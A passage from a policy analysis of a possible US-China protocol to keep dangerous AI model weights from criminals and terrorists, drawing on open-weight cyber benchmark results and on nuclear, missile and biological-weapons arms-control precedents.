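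Two of the accused firms, Z.ai and DeepSeek, made the open-weight models that did well in the British tests described below, so the route matters to a protocol on non-state actors even if the two governments never agree on who copied whom. They may not need to agree, because a rule requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights would apply however the model got those abilities. An analyst cited in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) suggested that the dispute may come up at later rounds of the dialogue.

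### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. It measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months. The four-month lag amounted to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

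The lag in the abilities that matter to a criminal may be longer or shorter than a general index suggests. The best public evidence on cyber skills is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier when it came out. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on the GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro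 results that matched a frontier model. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI tested only cyber skills and warns readers not to infer anything about other capabilities. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate when an open-weight model will match a closed one at helping someone make a pathogen. It also can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks, and it thinks its method slightly understates what the open models can do.

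Other measurements are a reason for caution about the claim that the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, was six to seven months behind on cyber skills. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the lag may not have grown since July, but a drafter has little reason to assume it has shrunk. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. That is compatible with AISI's result, because a model a few months behind can be much weaker when the frontier moves quickly.

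### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The lag between open and closed models is only part of the problem, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability also falls. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. The best model of the day gets more expensive to train each year, so few organisations can build it. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough for a particular attack, and that keeps getting cheaper to build.

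Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. This is only an illustration, since it extrapolates from one company's claim about an old model. On these numbers, a gang that had to train its own model would wait years, rather than the months it would wait if it could download one.

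The cost of running a model falls too. AISI compared prices for pairs of models on tasks that both models always solved. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so the true costs may differ. A low price matters most to a criminal who wants to try the same attack on thousands of victims.

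Hardware requirements do not hold back non-state actors for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A criminal can then run such a model on his own computer, so customer checks at cloud companies cannot stop him.

### A worked example of the delay

A clause that closes one route delays a non-state actor only until the next one opens. The delay it gains is therefore:

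> the earliest opening date among all routes with the clause, minus the earliest opening date without it

Suppose a closed model shows a new cyber capability in month 0, and its developer keeps the model from general sale. Open-weight models match the capability between months 4 and 7, as in AISI's tests. Suppose also that a developer in a third country, whom the protocol does not bind, would publish an equivalent model in month 12. Nobody has measured that last date, so it is only an assumption. The table shows the effect of a clause under which governments hold back open weights with this capability.

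| What happens | Earliest route without the clause | Earliest route with it | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back weights | Month 4 to 7 | Month 12 | 5 to 8 months |
| Only the United States does | Month 4 to 7 | Month 4 to 7 | None |
| Both do, but thieves take the weights in month 3 | Month 3 | Month 3 | None |
| Both do, but thieves take the weights in month 9 | Month 4 to 7 | Month 9 | 2 to 5 months |

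The second row assumes that the first open-weight models to catch up will be Chinese, as the two in AISI's tests were. This is why the United States needs China's agreement to such a clause.

The third row supports combining better security with limits on open-weight releases. If thieves would otherwise succeed in month 3, better security alone delays the capability until the open-weight release in months 4 to 7, a gain of 1 to 4 months. Holding back open weights alone gains nothing, because the theft still happens in month 3. Doing both delays the capability until month 12, a gain of 9 months. Negotiators who judged each clause separately would undervalue both.

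The result depends heavily on the assumed date of the third-country release. If that release came in month 8, holding back both countries' weights would gain only 1 to 4 months. It might also come after month 12, because developers elsewhere would no longer have the newest Chinese weights to build on. With Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months for the cyber lag, the first row would be 5 to 6 months.

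The formula also treats each route as either open or shut, which is too simple for access through accounts. When a company sells a model to the public, some criminals will get past its safeguards on the first day and others never will. Restricting open weights adds no delay for the first group. The calculation works best for a capability that the developer withholds altogether, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

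### What the delay is worth

Whether a delay of five to eight months is worth an international agreement depends on what people do with the time. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors (a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI) want to deny terrorists dangerous AI much as governments deny them materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They propose to track advanced chips and stop smugglers, protect model weights, and have AI companies detect and block malicious use.

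Their case rests on two claims. First, a single terrorist attack with AI could do unprecedented damage, so every layer of prevention is worth having. Second, advanced chips resemble enriched uranium, since few companies can make the chips and officials can count them. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation above 95% between the computation that went into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. They conclude that a group without chips will have little AI capability.

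Toner, a policy researcher, accepts that advanced AI could make terrible attacks easier and that enough people would try them. But she thinks the comparison with uranium fails over time. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, she argues, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because of the traces in the soil. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She thinks AI is like this because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip in a couple of years. Export controls may limit who can build the largest clusters, but they are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

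Toner's argument about the long run is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation across models of different sizes, which does not show that a given ability will always need the same amount of computation. The GPT-3 example and Epoch AI's finding on consumer hardware both suggest that it will not. A clause meant to keep a fixed capability from criminals forever would probably fail, and as it failed, the two governments would have to watch more and more people.

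The disagreement about the next year or two is much smaller. Toner favours limited, targeted measures that delay the wide availability of a capability. She calls the time before it becomes widely available an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. In the worked example, the buffer is 4 to 7 months without the clause and 12 with it. She doesn't claim this will always be enough, and says she doesn't like the world's chances if several new threats arrive together within a few years.

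Bernardi and colleagues suggest using the time to adapt, which they divide into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For a cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance could include better detection of intrusions and agreements to bring attackers to justice across borders. Defence could include using AI to protect computer systems and setting up networks for companies to share warnings. Remedy could include spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. They give these as examples and do not claim that each would work. They also point out that adaptation does not restrict useful applications, whereas a filter that blocks dangerous virology may also block a student who wants to learn how to fight a disease.

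In five to eight months, a bank can repair known flaws, especially if it gets early access to the withheld model, and companies can set up a way to share warnings. Replacing the old control systems of a power grid takes far longer. Even ordinary repairs carry a risk, because attackers can use a published fix to exploit the flaw before users install it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use the delay to find flaws therefore also need to get the repairs to users quickly.

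Preparing for biological threats is harder. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. A government could buy masks within the extra months, but it could not develop a universal flu vaccine. Such work has to begin before a dangerous capability appears, based on a forecast that could be wrong. Toner judged early on that models that help novices make known pathogens were already foreseeable. The Boston laboratory trial later found that novices with mid-2025 models finished the central tasks no more often than those without. That result is not a strong reason to have waited, since protective equipment and disease monitoring also help against natural outbreaks.

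Each government can do nearly all of this defensive work alone, and so can companies and local authorities. A government needs the other mainly to delay the capability's spread to non-state actors. A clause on withholding model weights could therefore have an end date, and each side could announce beforehand which defences it intends to finish by then.

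## What nuclear and missile agreements did about third parties

To keep model weights from criminals, the United States and China would have to cooperate on a technology they are competing over. Washington and Moscow cooperated in this way on nuclear weapons in 1968. In the 1990s they began to secure nuclear material together, and in 2005 they signed an arrangement to keep shoulder-fired missiles from criminals and terrorists. Parts of these agreements would work for AI, but others depend on features of bombs and missiles that model weights lack.

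### "Any recipient whatsoever"

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The members that meet this definition are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

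Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". It also forbids them to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire such weapons. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them.

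Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons to any recipient, including an ally, another nuclear power, the joint force of an alliance or a terrorist group. Its ban on assistance mentions only states. Read literally, the article stops a government from giving a private group a finished bomb but not from helping the group build one. The Security Council dealt with private groups much later, in Resolution 1540. An AI protocol that copied Article I word for word would have the same gap, so its ban on assistance should also cover any recipient.

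The preamble gives the official reason for the treaty, that the spread of nuclear weapons would "seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". Each superpower also had its own reasons. Moscow wanted above all to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons, and it objected to an American plan for a NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles. Washington was alarmed by China's first nuclear test in 1964 and feared that many more countries would follow. The Americans dropped the fleet plan, and the Soviets tolerated the existing arrangement, under which American weapons were kept on allied soil in American custody.

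Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave up any of its own weapons. By later estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 9,000 warheads in 1968 to about 40,000 in 1986. The two governments therefore kept a common policy towards third parties through some of the worst years of their own arms race. This is an encouraging precedent for the United States and China agreeing on AI while they compete.

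Countries without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for renouncing them. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article V offered them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, then expected to be useful for digging canals and mines, at prices that excluded research costs. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. But the inspections in Article III apply only to states without nuclear weapons. China denounced the treaty as a way for two superpowers to protect their monopoly, and did not join until 1992. Other governments could easily make the same complaint about an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing.

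The ban on transfers in Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would suit one part of an AI protocol, since each government could promise never to give dangerous weights to a militia or a hacking group. It would be harder to apply to companies. Governments don't sell access to their warheads, but AI companies do sell access to their models, so a protocol would have to distinguish between handing over the weights and selling supervised access. Publishing weights also transfers them to anyone who wants them, so an AI version of Article I would end open-weight releases above the capability threshold. Much of that burden would fall on Chinese developers.

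The nuclear-armed governments that signed the NPT owned their bombs, so they could keep the promise by controlling their own armed forces. To make a similar promise about AI work, Washington and Beijing would first need legal powers over private developers. The bargain in Articles IV to VI has no equivalent for non-state actors, because nobody will compensate criminal groups for going without a model.

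### Material that inspectors can count

Inspectors can check whether countries keep their NPT promises because a nuclear weapon needs one of a few materials that are very hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and bomb-makers usually want about 90%. Raising the share takes thousands of centrifuges or an even larger plant of another kind. The alternative is plutonium, which a country has to produce in a reactor and then separate chemically from intensely radioactive fuel. Either way, the country needs buildings, equipment and specialists that are difficult to hide.

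The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, uses a unit called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
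| Less enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

The operator of a plant keeps accounts of its material much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock, and the inspectors check them with this sum:

> material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the inspectors measure 519 kg, the 1 kg unaccounted for, one-eighth of a significant quantity, could be a measurement error or a theft. At the largest plants, ordinary errors can add up to more than a significant quantity in a year, so the agency also uses seals and cameras. But a theft of enough plutonium for a bomb will usually leave a gap in the accounts that somebody can look for.

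The same calculation cannot detect the theft of weights, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so opening and closing stock are equal. The developer may still notice unusual traffic on its network. If each weight takes up one byte, a model with a trillion weights fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Setting a significant quantity for weights would also be pointless, since a thief with one copy can make as many more as he likes.

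Chips are the closest thing in AI to fissile material. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. His proposal resembles Article III of the NPT, which lets members export nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states only if it will be under inspection. He argues that the chip supply chain is even easier to control than the nuclear one. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

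*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Under it, nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored building than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025). The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from training a machine far more intelligent than humans, and a limit on chips makes sense for that because such training takes thousands of them. The limit would do much less against theft, because 16 H100s are enough to run some large open-weight models, so a gang with a stolen model could stay within it.

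### Guarding the stores together

In the last weeks of the Soviet Union, American officials worried less about a Soviet attack than about who would guard the Soviet arsenal. In November 1991 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help dismantle and secure it. The Nunn-Lugar programme ran for more than two decades. By the Pentagon's count, it deactivated more than 7,600 warheads and destroyed about 900 intercontinental missiles. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

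Most of those figures measure disarmament, which has little to do with preventing theft. The work on storage is a better precedent for AI. The programme improved security at 24 Russian warhead storage sites, and the US Energy Department paid for fences, radiation detectors and inventory systems at sites that held loose plutonium and uranium. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan, more than 20 times the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency considers might be enough for a bomb.

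The National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006) reprints a formal agreement covering the "physical protection, control, and accounting" of nuclear material. Presidents Bush and Putin extended this work at a summit in Bratislava in February 2005. According to *U.S. and Russia Sign Bratislava Accord* (2005), they agreed on the first comprehensive joint plan for security upgrades at Russian nuclear sites, including those of the defence ministry. The White House's *U.S.-Russia Joint Fact Sheet* (2005) adds that they would share "best practices", a phrase Bessent also used about AI in 2026, and prepare together for nuclear emergencies.

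The fact sheet says that facilities in both countries met current requirements but that these requirements had to keep rising as the terrorist threat changed. This wording let Russia accept help without admitting that its stores were unsafe. Similar wording could let American and Chinese AI companies improve their security without anyone having to say whose was worse.

The cooperation had survived many quarrels, and when its legal basis was about to expire in June 2013, the two governments signed a replacement. The U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission's *2013 Joint Report* (2013) described them as "long-time partners" in nuclear security. But Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and by the end of that year it had stopped most of the American-funded security work on its territory.

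China and the United States have a smaller precedent of their own. Their nuclear laboratories began cooperating in the mid-1990s on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, but stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. The two governments later tried a narrower project, a nuclear security training centre. They signed a memorandum on it in January 2011, and it opened in Beijing in March 2016. China built it and the United States supplied equipment. The centre was designed to train about 2,000 people a year from China and the wider region on its own premises, so American experts did not need to enter Chinese weapons sites.

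This is a better model for AI than Nunn-Lugar. Russia let foreigners into some very secret sites in the 1990s because it was short of money, and China today has no reason to do the same. But American and Chinese engineers could practise protecting a dummy model in a joint training centre without seeing inside each other's companies. The episode of 1999 also suggests that a dispute over stolen technology, such as the American accusation of large-scale distillation in September 2026, could end cooperation on security for years but not necessarily for good.

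The shared motive carries over, since a terrorist who stole plutonium in Russia could have used it in New York, and a criminal who steals weights in California can attack a bank in Shanghai. But the motive is more mixed for AI, because each government might well want the other's best weights, whereas American intelligence agencies had no use for stolen Russian plutonium. American experts who helped a Chinese laboratory keep out thieves would also help it keep out American spies, and detailed advice on defence would show the other side where to attack. The two governments could still share general standards, such as how many employees may have access to weights, but they are unlikely to share details of how a particular data centre protects them.

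### The missile arrangement of 2005

The closest precedent for a protocol on non-state actors came out of the same Bratislava summit. On 24 February 2005 the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, and the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, signed an arrangement on man-portable air defence systems (MANPADS), which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-Russia Arrangement on Cooperation in Enhancing Control of Man-Portable Air Defense Systems* (2005) describes the danger as "criminals, terrorists, and other non-state actors". It estimates that factories worldwide had made about a million of the missiles and that such groups held thousands.

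The two sides agreed to help each other destroy surplus missiles, to exchange information on guarding and counting the rest, and to coordinate against their spread. They also agreed to tell each other about sales to third countries. Washington was worried at the time about reports that Russia planned to sell such missiles to Syria, according to Dawn's *Deal signed on shoulder-fired missiles* (2005), but Ivanov made it clear that the arrangement neither restricted nor banned the trade. Even this modest text took the two defence ministries six months to draft, he said in RIA Novosti's *RUSSIA, US SIGN AGREEMENT ON MANPADS* (2005).

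The exchange of sales data between Russia and the United States left out sales by all other producing countries. Ivanov explained the exchange by saying, incorrectly, that only Russia and the United States made the missiles. The Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* lists China, France, Sweden and Britain among the other major producers, and counts more than 30 producing countries today.

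Work under the U.S.-Russia MANPADS arrangement began promptly. Experts met in Moscow in December 2005 and in Washington in April 2006, and by then the two sides had exchanged data on their sales twice, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Joint United States-Russian Federation Statement on the U.S.-Russia MANPADS Arrangement* (2006). A leaked American cable on the sixth meeting, in July 2009, gives a much fuller picture. Ramos published it in Mexico as *S E C R E T STATE 081957* (2010). The cable is an American account, and the Russian delegation might have described parts of the meeting differently.

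By 2009 the two sides were reporting every quarter. The United States had sold none of the missiles abroad in the first half of the year. Russia reported that it had sold Venezuela 100 modern Igla-S missiles and 90 gripstocks, the reusable handles from which a soldier fires them. The Americans feared that some would reach the FARC, a guerrilla movement in neighbouring Colombia, because the FARC already had Russian ammunition sold to Venezuela. The Russians replied that the meeting was about missiles, not ammunition. They said their contract with Venezuela allowed them to inspect the missiles at any time, but they had never done so and had no plans to. The Americans urged them to inspect without waiting for a sign of trouble.

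Other inquiries went little better. The Americans asked for a list of past Russian sales to Eritrea, because missiles from there had turned up in Somalia. The Russians answered that they had destroyed all records from before 2000, as their secrecy laws required, and that the Eritrean government had denied everything when they asked about the missiles. Russia, in turn, complained about Polish missiles that had gone to Georgia and then appeared in Chechnya. After the Americans responded, Moscow took the matter up with Poland. The arrangement's most useful function was probably to let each government raise a particular leak and expect at least some answer.

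The United States destroyed missiles through its own programme with other governments, which had begun before the arrangement. It said in 2005 that it had destroyed or disabled more than 10,500 in 12 countries, and by the 2009 meeting the total was over 30,000 in 27 countries. After four years of the arrangement, the Russians were still only proposing joint destruction projects. Reporting under the arrangement also did not prevent Russia from arming Venezuela, which had about 5,000 Igla-S missiles by 2017, according to a Reuters report that the Arms Control Association cites.

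The arrangement seems to have faded without a formal end. At first the experts met twice within five months, but in July 2009 they tentatively set the next meeting for autumn 2010 at the earliest. Public traces of their work are rare after that. A parallel agreement had a clearer end. In May 2009 Russia and Ukraine agreed to inform each other about trade in the same kinds of missile. Ukraine cancelled the agreement in October 2015 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine stops exchange of info with Russia on Igla, Strela air defense*), more than a year after Russia annexed Crimea. At a European security meeting in 2021, recorded in OSCE's *968th PLENARY MEETING OF THE FORUM*, Russia cited the withdrawal as evidence that Ukraine could not be trusted with its missile stocks.

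The arrangement also did not address governments that arm non-state groups on purpose. The United States gave Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters in the 1980s and later failed to recover many of them. The Arms Control Association reports that Russian proxies in Ukraine had advanced missiles before the 2022 invasion. The published summaries of the arrangement mention no ban on such transfers.

For AI, exchanging sales data would be less valuable, because anyone can already see which weights a company has published. The two governments would gain more from telling each other about events a company would rather hide, such as the theft of a model. They could also copy the regular meetings at which experts raise particular cases. A draft protocol should avoid the weaknesses the cable reveals. It should cover any model above the capability threshold, because if it covered only "frontier models",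 a government could refuse to discuss an older model in criminal hands, as the Russians refused to discuss ammunition. It should also require companies to keep access logs for a fixed number of years, and it should set dates for routine security checks so that no one has to prove a leak before a check can take place.

A missile is easier to investigate than a stolen model because it is a physical object, often carries factory markings, and can be fired only once. Investigators who find one in Somalia can photograph it and ask where it came from. They may never see a stolen model, because the thief can run it on his own computer and leave only the effects of his attacks as evidence.

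### Was it only the uranium?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the nuclear comparison in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They argue that nonproliferation was still only "somewhat enforceable", and only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and competitors catch up within months. Like Toner, they expect permanent controls to become increasingly intrusive, extending from open weights to hosted models and perhaps eventually to the movement of researchers. Even then, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could make the controls ineffective.

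In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and he later ran a private network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received drawings of a warhead. Controls failed to contain these designs, which can be copied, as model weights can. Libya never got a bomb, largely because it still had to build and run the centrifuges. A criminal group that copies a model's weights faces no comparable task, since it can run them on rented or purchased computers.

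One reply to this objection is that a protocol could aim only to stop thieves from copying a particular model while just a few companies have anything like it, rather than to stop the rest of the world from learning how to build one. That is closer to guarding a few warhead stores than to policing the world's uranium. Belfield's discussion of how to regulate training gives this reply some support. He estimates that governments could concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies, because hardly anyone else can afford to train a frontier model. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms made such training cheap.

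Having few holders helps because every additional one is another chance for a thief. If each of *n* companies has the same probability *p* of losing its weights in a year, and the thefts are independent of one another, then

> the probability of at least one theft in the year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight companies and a 5% probability of theft at each, the chance of at least one theft is about 34%. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows the true probability. If each company halved its risk to 2.5%, the total would fall to about 18%. If only four companies held such weights, it would fall to about 19% even without better security. The formula also shows why one careless company can undo the efforts of the others. A thief who copies one set of weights can supply every criminal who wants them, whereas plutonium stolen for one bomb can make only that bomb.

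The reply is convincing for a model that its developer has withheld and nobody else can match, but not once someone publishes an equivalent, which for cyber skills has recently taken about four to seven months. Guarding a warhead store is still useful after 30 years, whereas companies would have to protect each new model afresh, and the benefit would not last nearly as long. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help if it gave defenders more time, so their objection, like Toner's, is much weaker against a promise to guard the newest weights for a few months.

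Even that promise would require better security than companies had when Belfield wrote in 2024. He reported that no AI company had reached the third level on a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". A protocol on non-state actors would have to guard against both, so the third level would be a sensible minimum for any company that holds a withheld model.

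## What biological arms control shows about rules without inspection

Model weights have more in common with germs than with plutonium. Microbes multiply, so a thief needs only a trace of a culture, and the laboratory would find nothing missing. The knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and hostile uses, and vaccine designers read many of the same papers as weapon designers. The equipment is dual-use too, and drug and food companies own thousands of fermenters and freeze-dryers. A small group can therefore attempt a biological weapon, though it could hardly enrich uranium. The comparison is weaker for physical work, since someone with a culture still has to grow, process and spread it, while a stolen model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself.

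Governments banned biological weapons half a century ago but have never agreed on inspectors. Their experience is a useful guide to what an AI protocol could achieve without inspection.

### A ban that each state enforces at home

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975 and has 189 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. In Article I they promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article contains no list of germs, so it also covers organisms nobody had thought of in 1972. But vaccine makers grow dangerous germs too, so anyone judging a suspicious laboratory has to work out what its owner intends.

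Article III forbids transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", the phrase the nuclear negotiators had used four years earlier. Its ban on assistance mentions states and international organisations but not private groups, which is much the same gap as in the nuclear treaty.

Article IV fills most of that gap. Each party must take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent what Article I bans "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". A government has to police its own laboratories, companies and citizens, but it has no right to police another country's. UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the measures vary with each country's legal system. The words "under its control anywhere" would be worth copying in an AI agreement, because a company may keep its model weights in a data centre abroad.

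Article IV sets no deadline, and governments were slow to act. The United States ratified the convention in 1975 but did not pass a criminal law specifically against biological weapons until 1990. China joined in 1984 and made illegally manufacturing or trading pathogens a specific crime in 2001.

Security Council Resolution 1540 repeated the duty for all weapons of mass destruction and extended it to every state. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, want governments to affirm that the resolution also covers AI that helps non-state actors make such weapons. Washington and Beijing could do this in one sentence, with no inspection and no new treaty. The affirmation would not help against ordinary hacking, which the resolution doesn't cover.

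### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and then broke it. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines, as cover for part of a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later found that the victims' locations formed a line downwind of a military plant, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts. Washington suspected a weapons accident early on but could not prove it. In 1992, after a senior scientist had defected in 1989 and the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russian president Boris Yeltsin finally admitted that the weapons programme had existed.

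The parties to the convention tried to add verification in the 1990s. Their draft protocol would have created an organisation to visit declared sites regularly and investigate suspicious ones, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. In early 2001 governments still disagreed about export controls and the scope of the visits, and that July the United States rejected the draft. The American delegation argued that inspectors would probably miss violations, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, and that their visits would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence programmes. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. Both arguments will return in any talks about inspecting AI companies, whose secrets are worth much more.

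Without inspectors, an innocent government also cannot easily clear its name. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026) reported that he offered no documented evidence. The convention has no binding mechanism for testing such a charge. A party can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation.

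A working group in Geneva has been trying since 2023 to strengthen the convention. It works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to the daily reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of August diplomats had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of its final report, but the remaining disputes are hard to settle. On verification, the report would mainly set up another group to discuss the subject, and the American delegation questioned whether any result of those discussions could be legally binding. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the working group, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session is set for 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group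 on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

In August, China wanted the report to acknowledge the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for biologists that Chinese and American academics had worked on together. The United States proposed deleting the sentence. If the two governments can't agree to mention a voluntary code, a protocol between them will need someone more neutral than either to write any shared technical standard.

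Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. It probably deserves some, but germs are also unreliable weapons that can infect the side using them, and nobody can say how many states would have built such weapons without the ban.

### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet case involved a government, but a protocol on non-state actors has to deal with groups more like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of followers, a great deal of money and several trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried to spread botulinum toxin, which causes paralysis, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have died from any of the cult's biological attacks.

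The law did little to restrain the cult. Japan had outlawed biological weapons in 1982, as Article IV required, but the police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation and didn't know what it was making. The cult also had little difficulty getting equipment, because it could buy it through its own companies.

Aum Shinrikyo lacked a lethal germ. Its anthrax came from a vaccine strain, which is practically harmless, and its toxin may have been too weak or too impure to hurt anyone. Lack of skill was probably the larger problem, since a more experienced team would have tested its material and discovered this. The cult's sprayers also clogged. It did better in chemistry, where it had a capable specialist, and in March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

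The anthrax letters of 2001 show what can happen when both limits are absent. They infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, and cleaning up postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist acting alone, who had the skill and worked with a lethal strain. He died before trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from.

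Two cases are too few to show how much each limit matters in general, but they suggest where AI would make a difference. A model can offer some of the skill that Aum lacked, though novices in the Boston trial gained little from its help. As models get better at this, it becomes more important to keep dangerous material from people who would misuse it.

### Export lists and laboratory rules

Governments have supplemented the convention with several controls on materials. The oldest international one is the Australia Group, which Western countries formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members are now 42 countries and the European Union. They agree on common lists of germs, toxins, chemicals and equipment, and each requires an export licence for those items under its own law.

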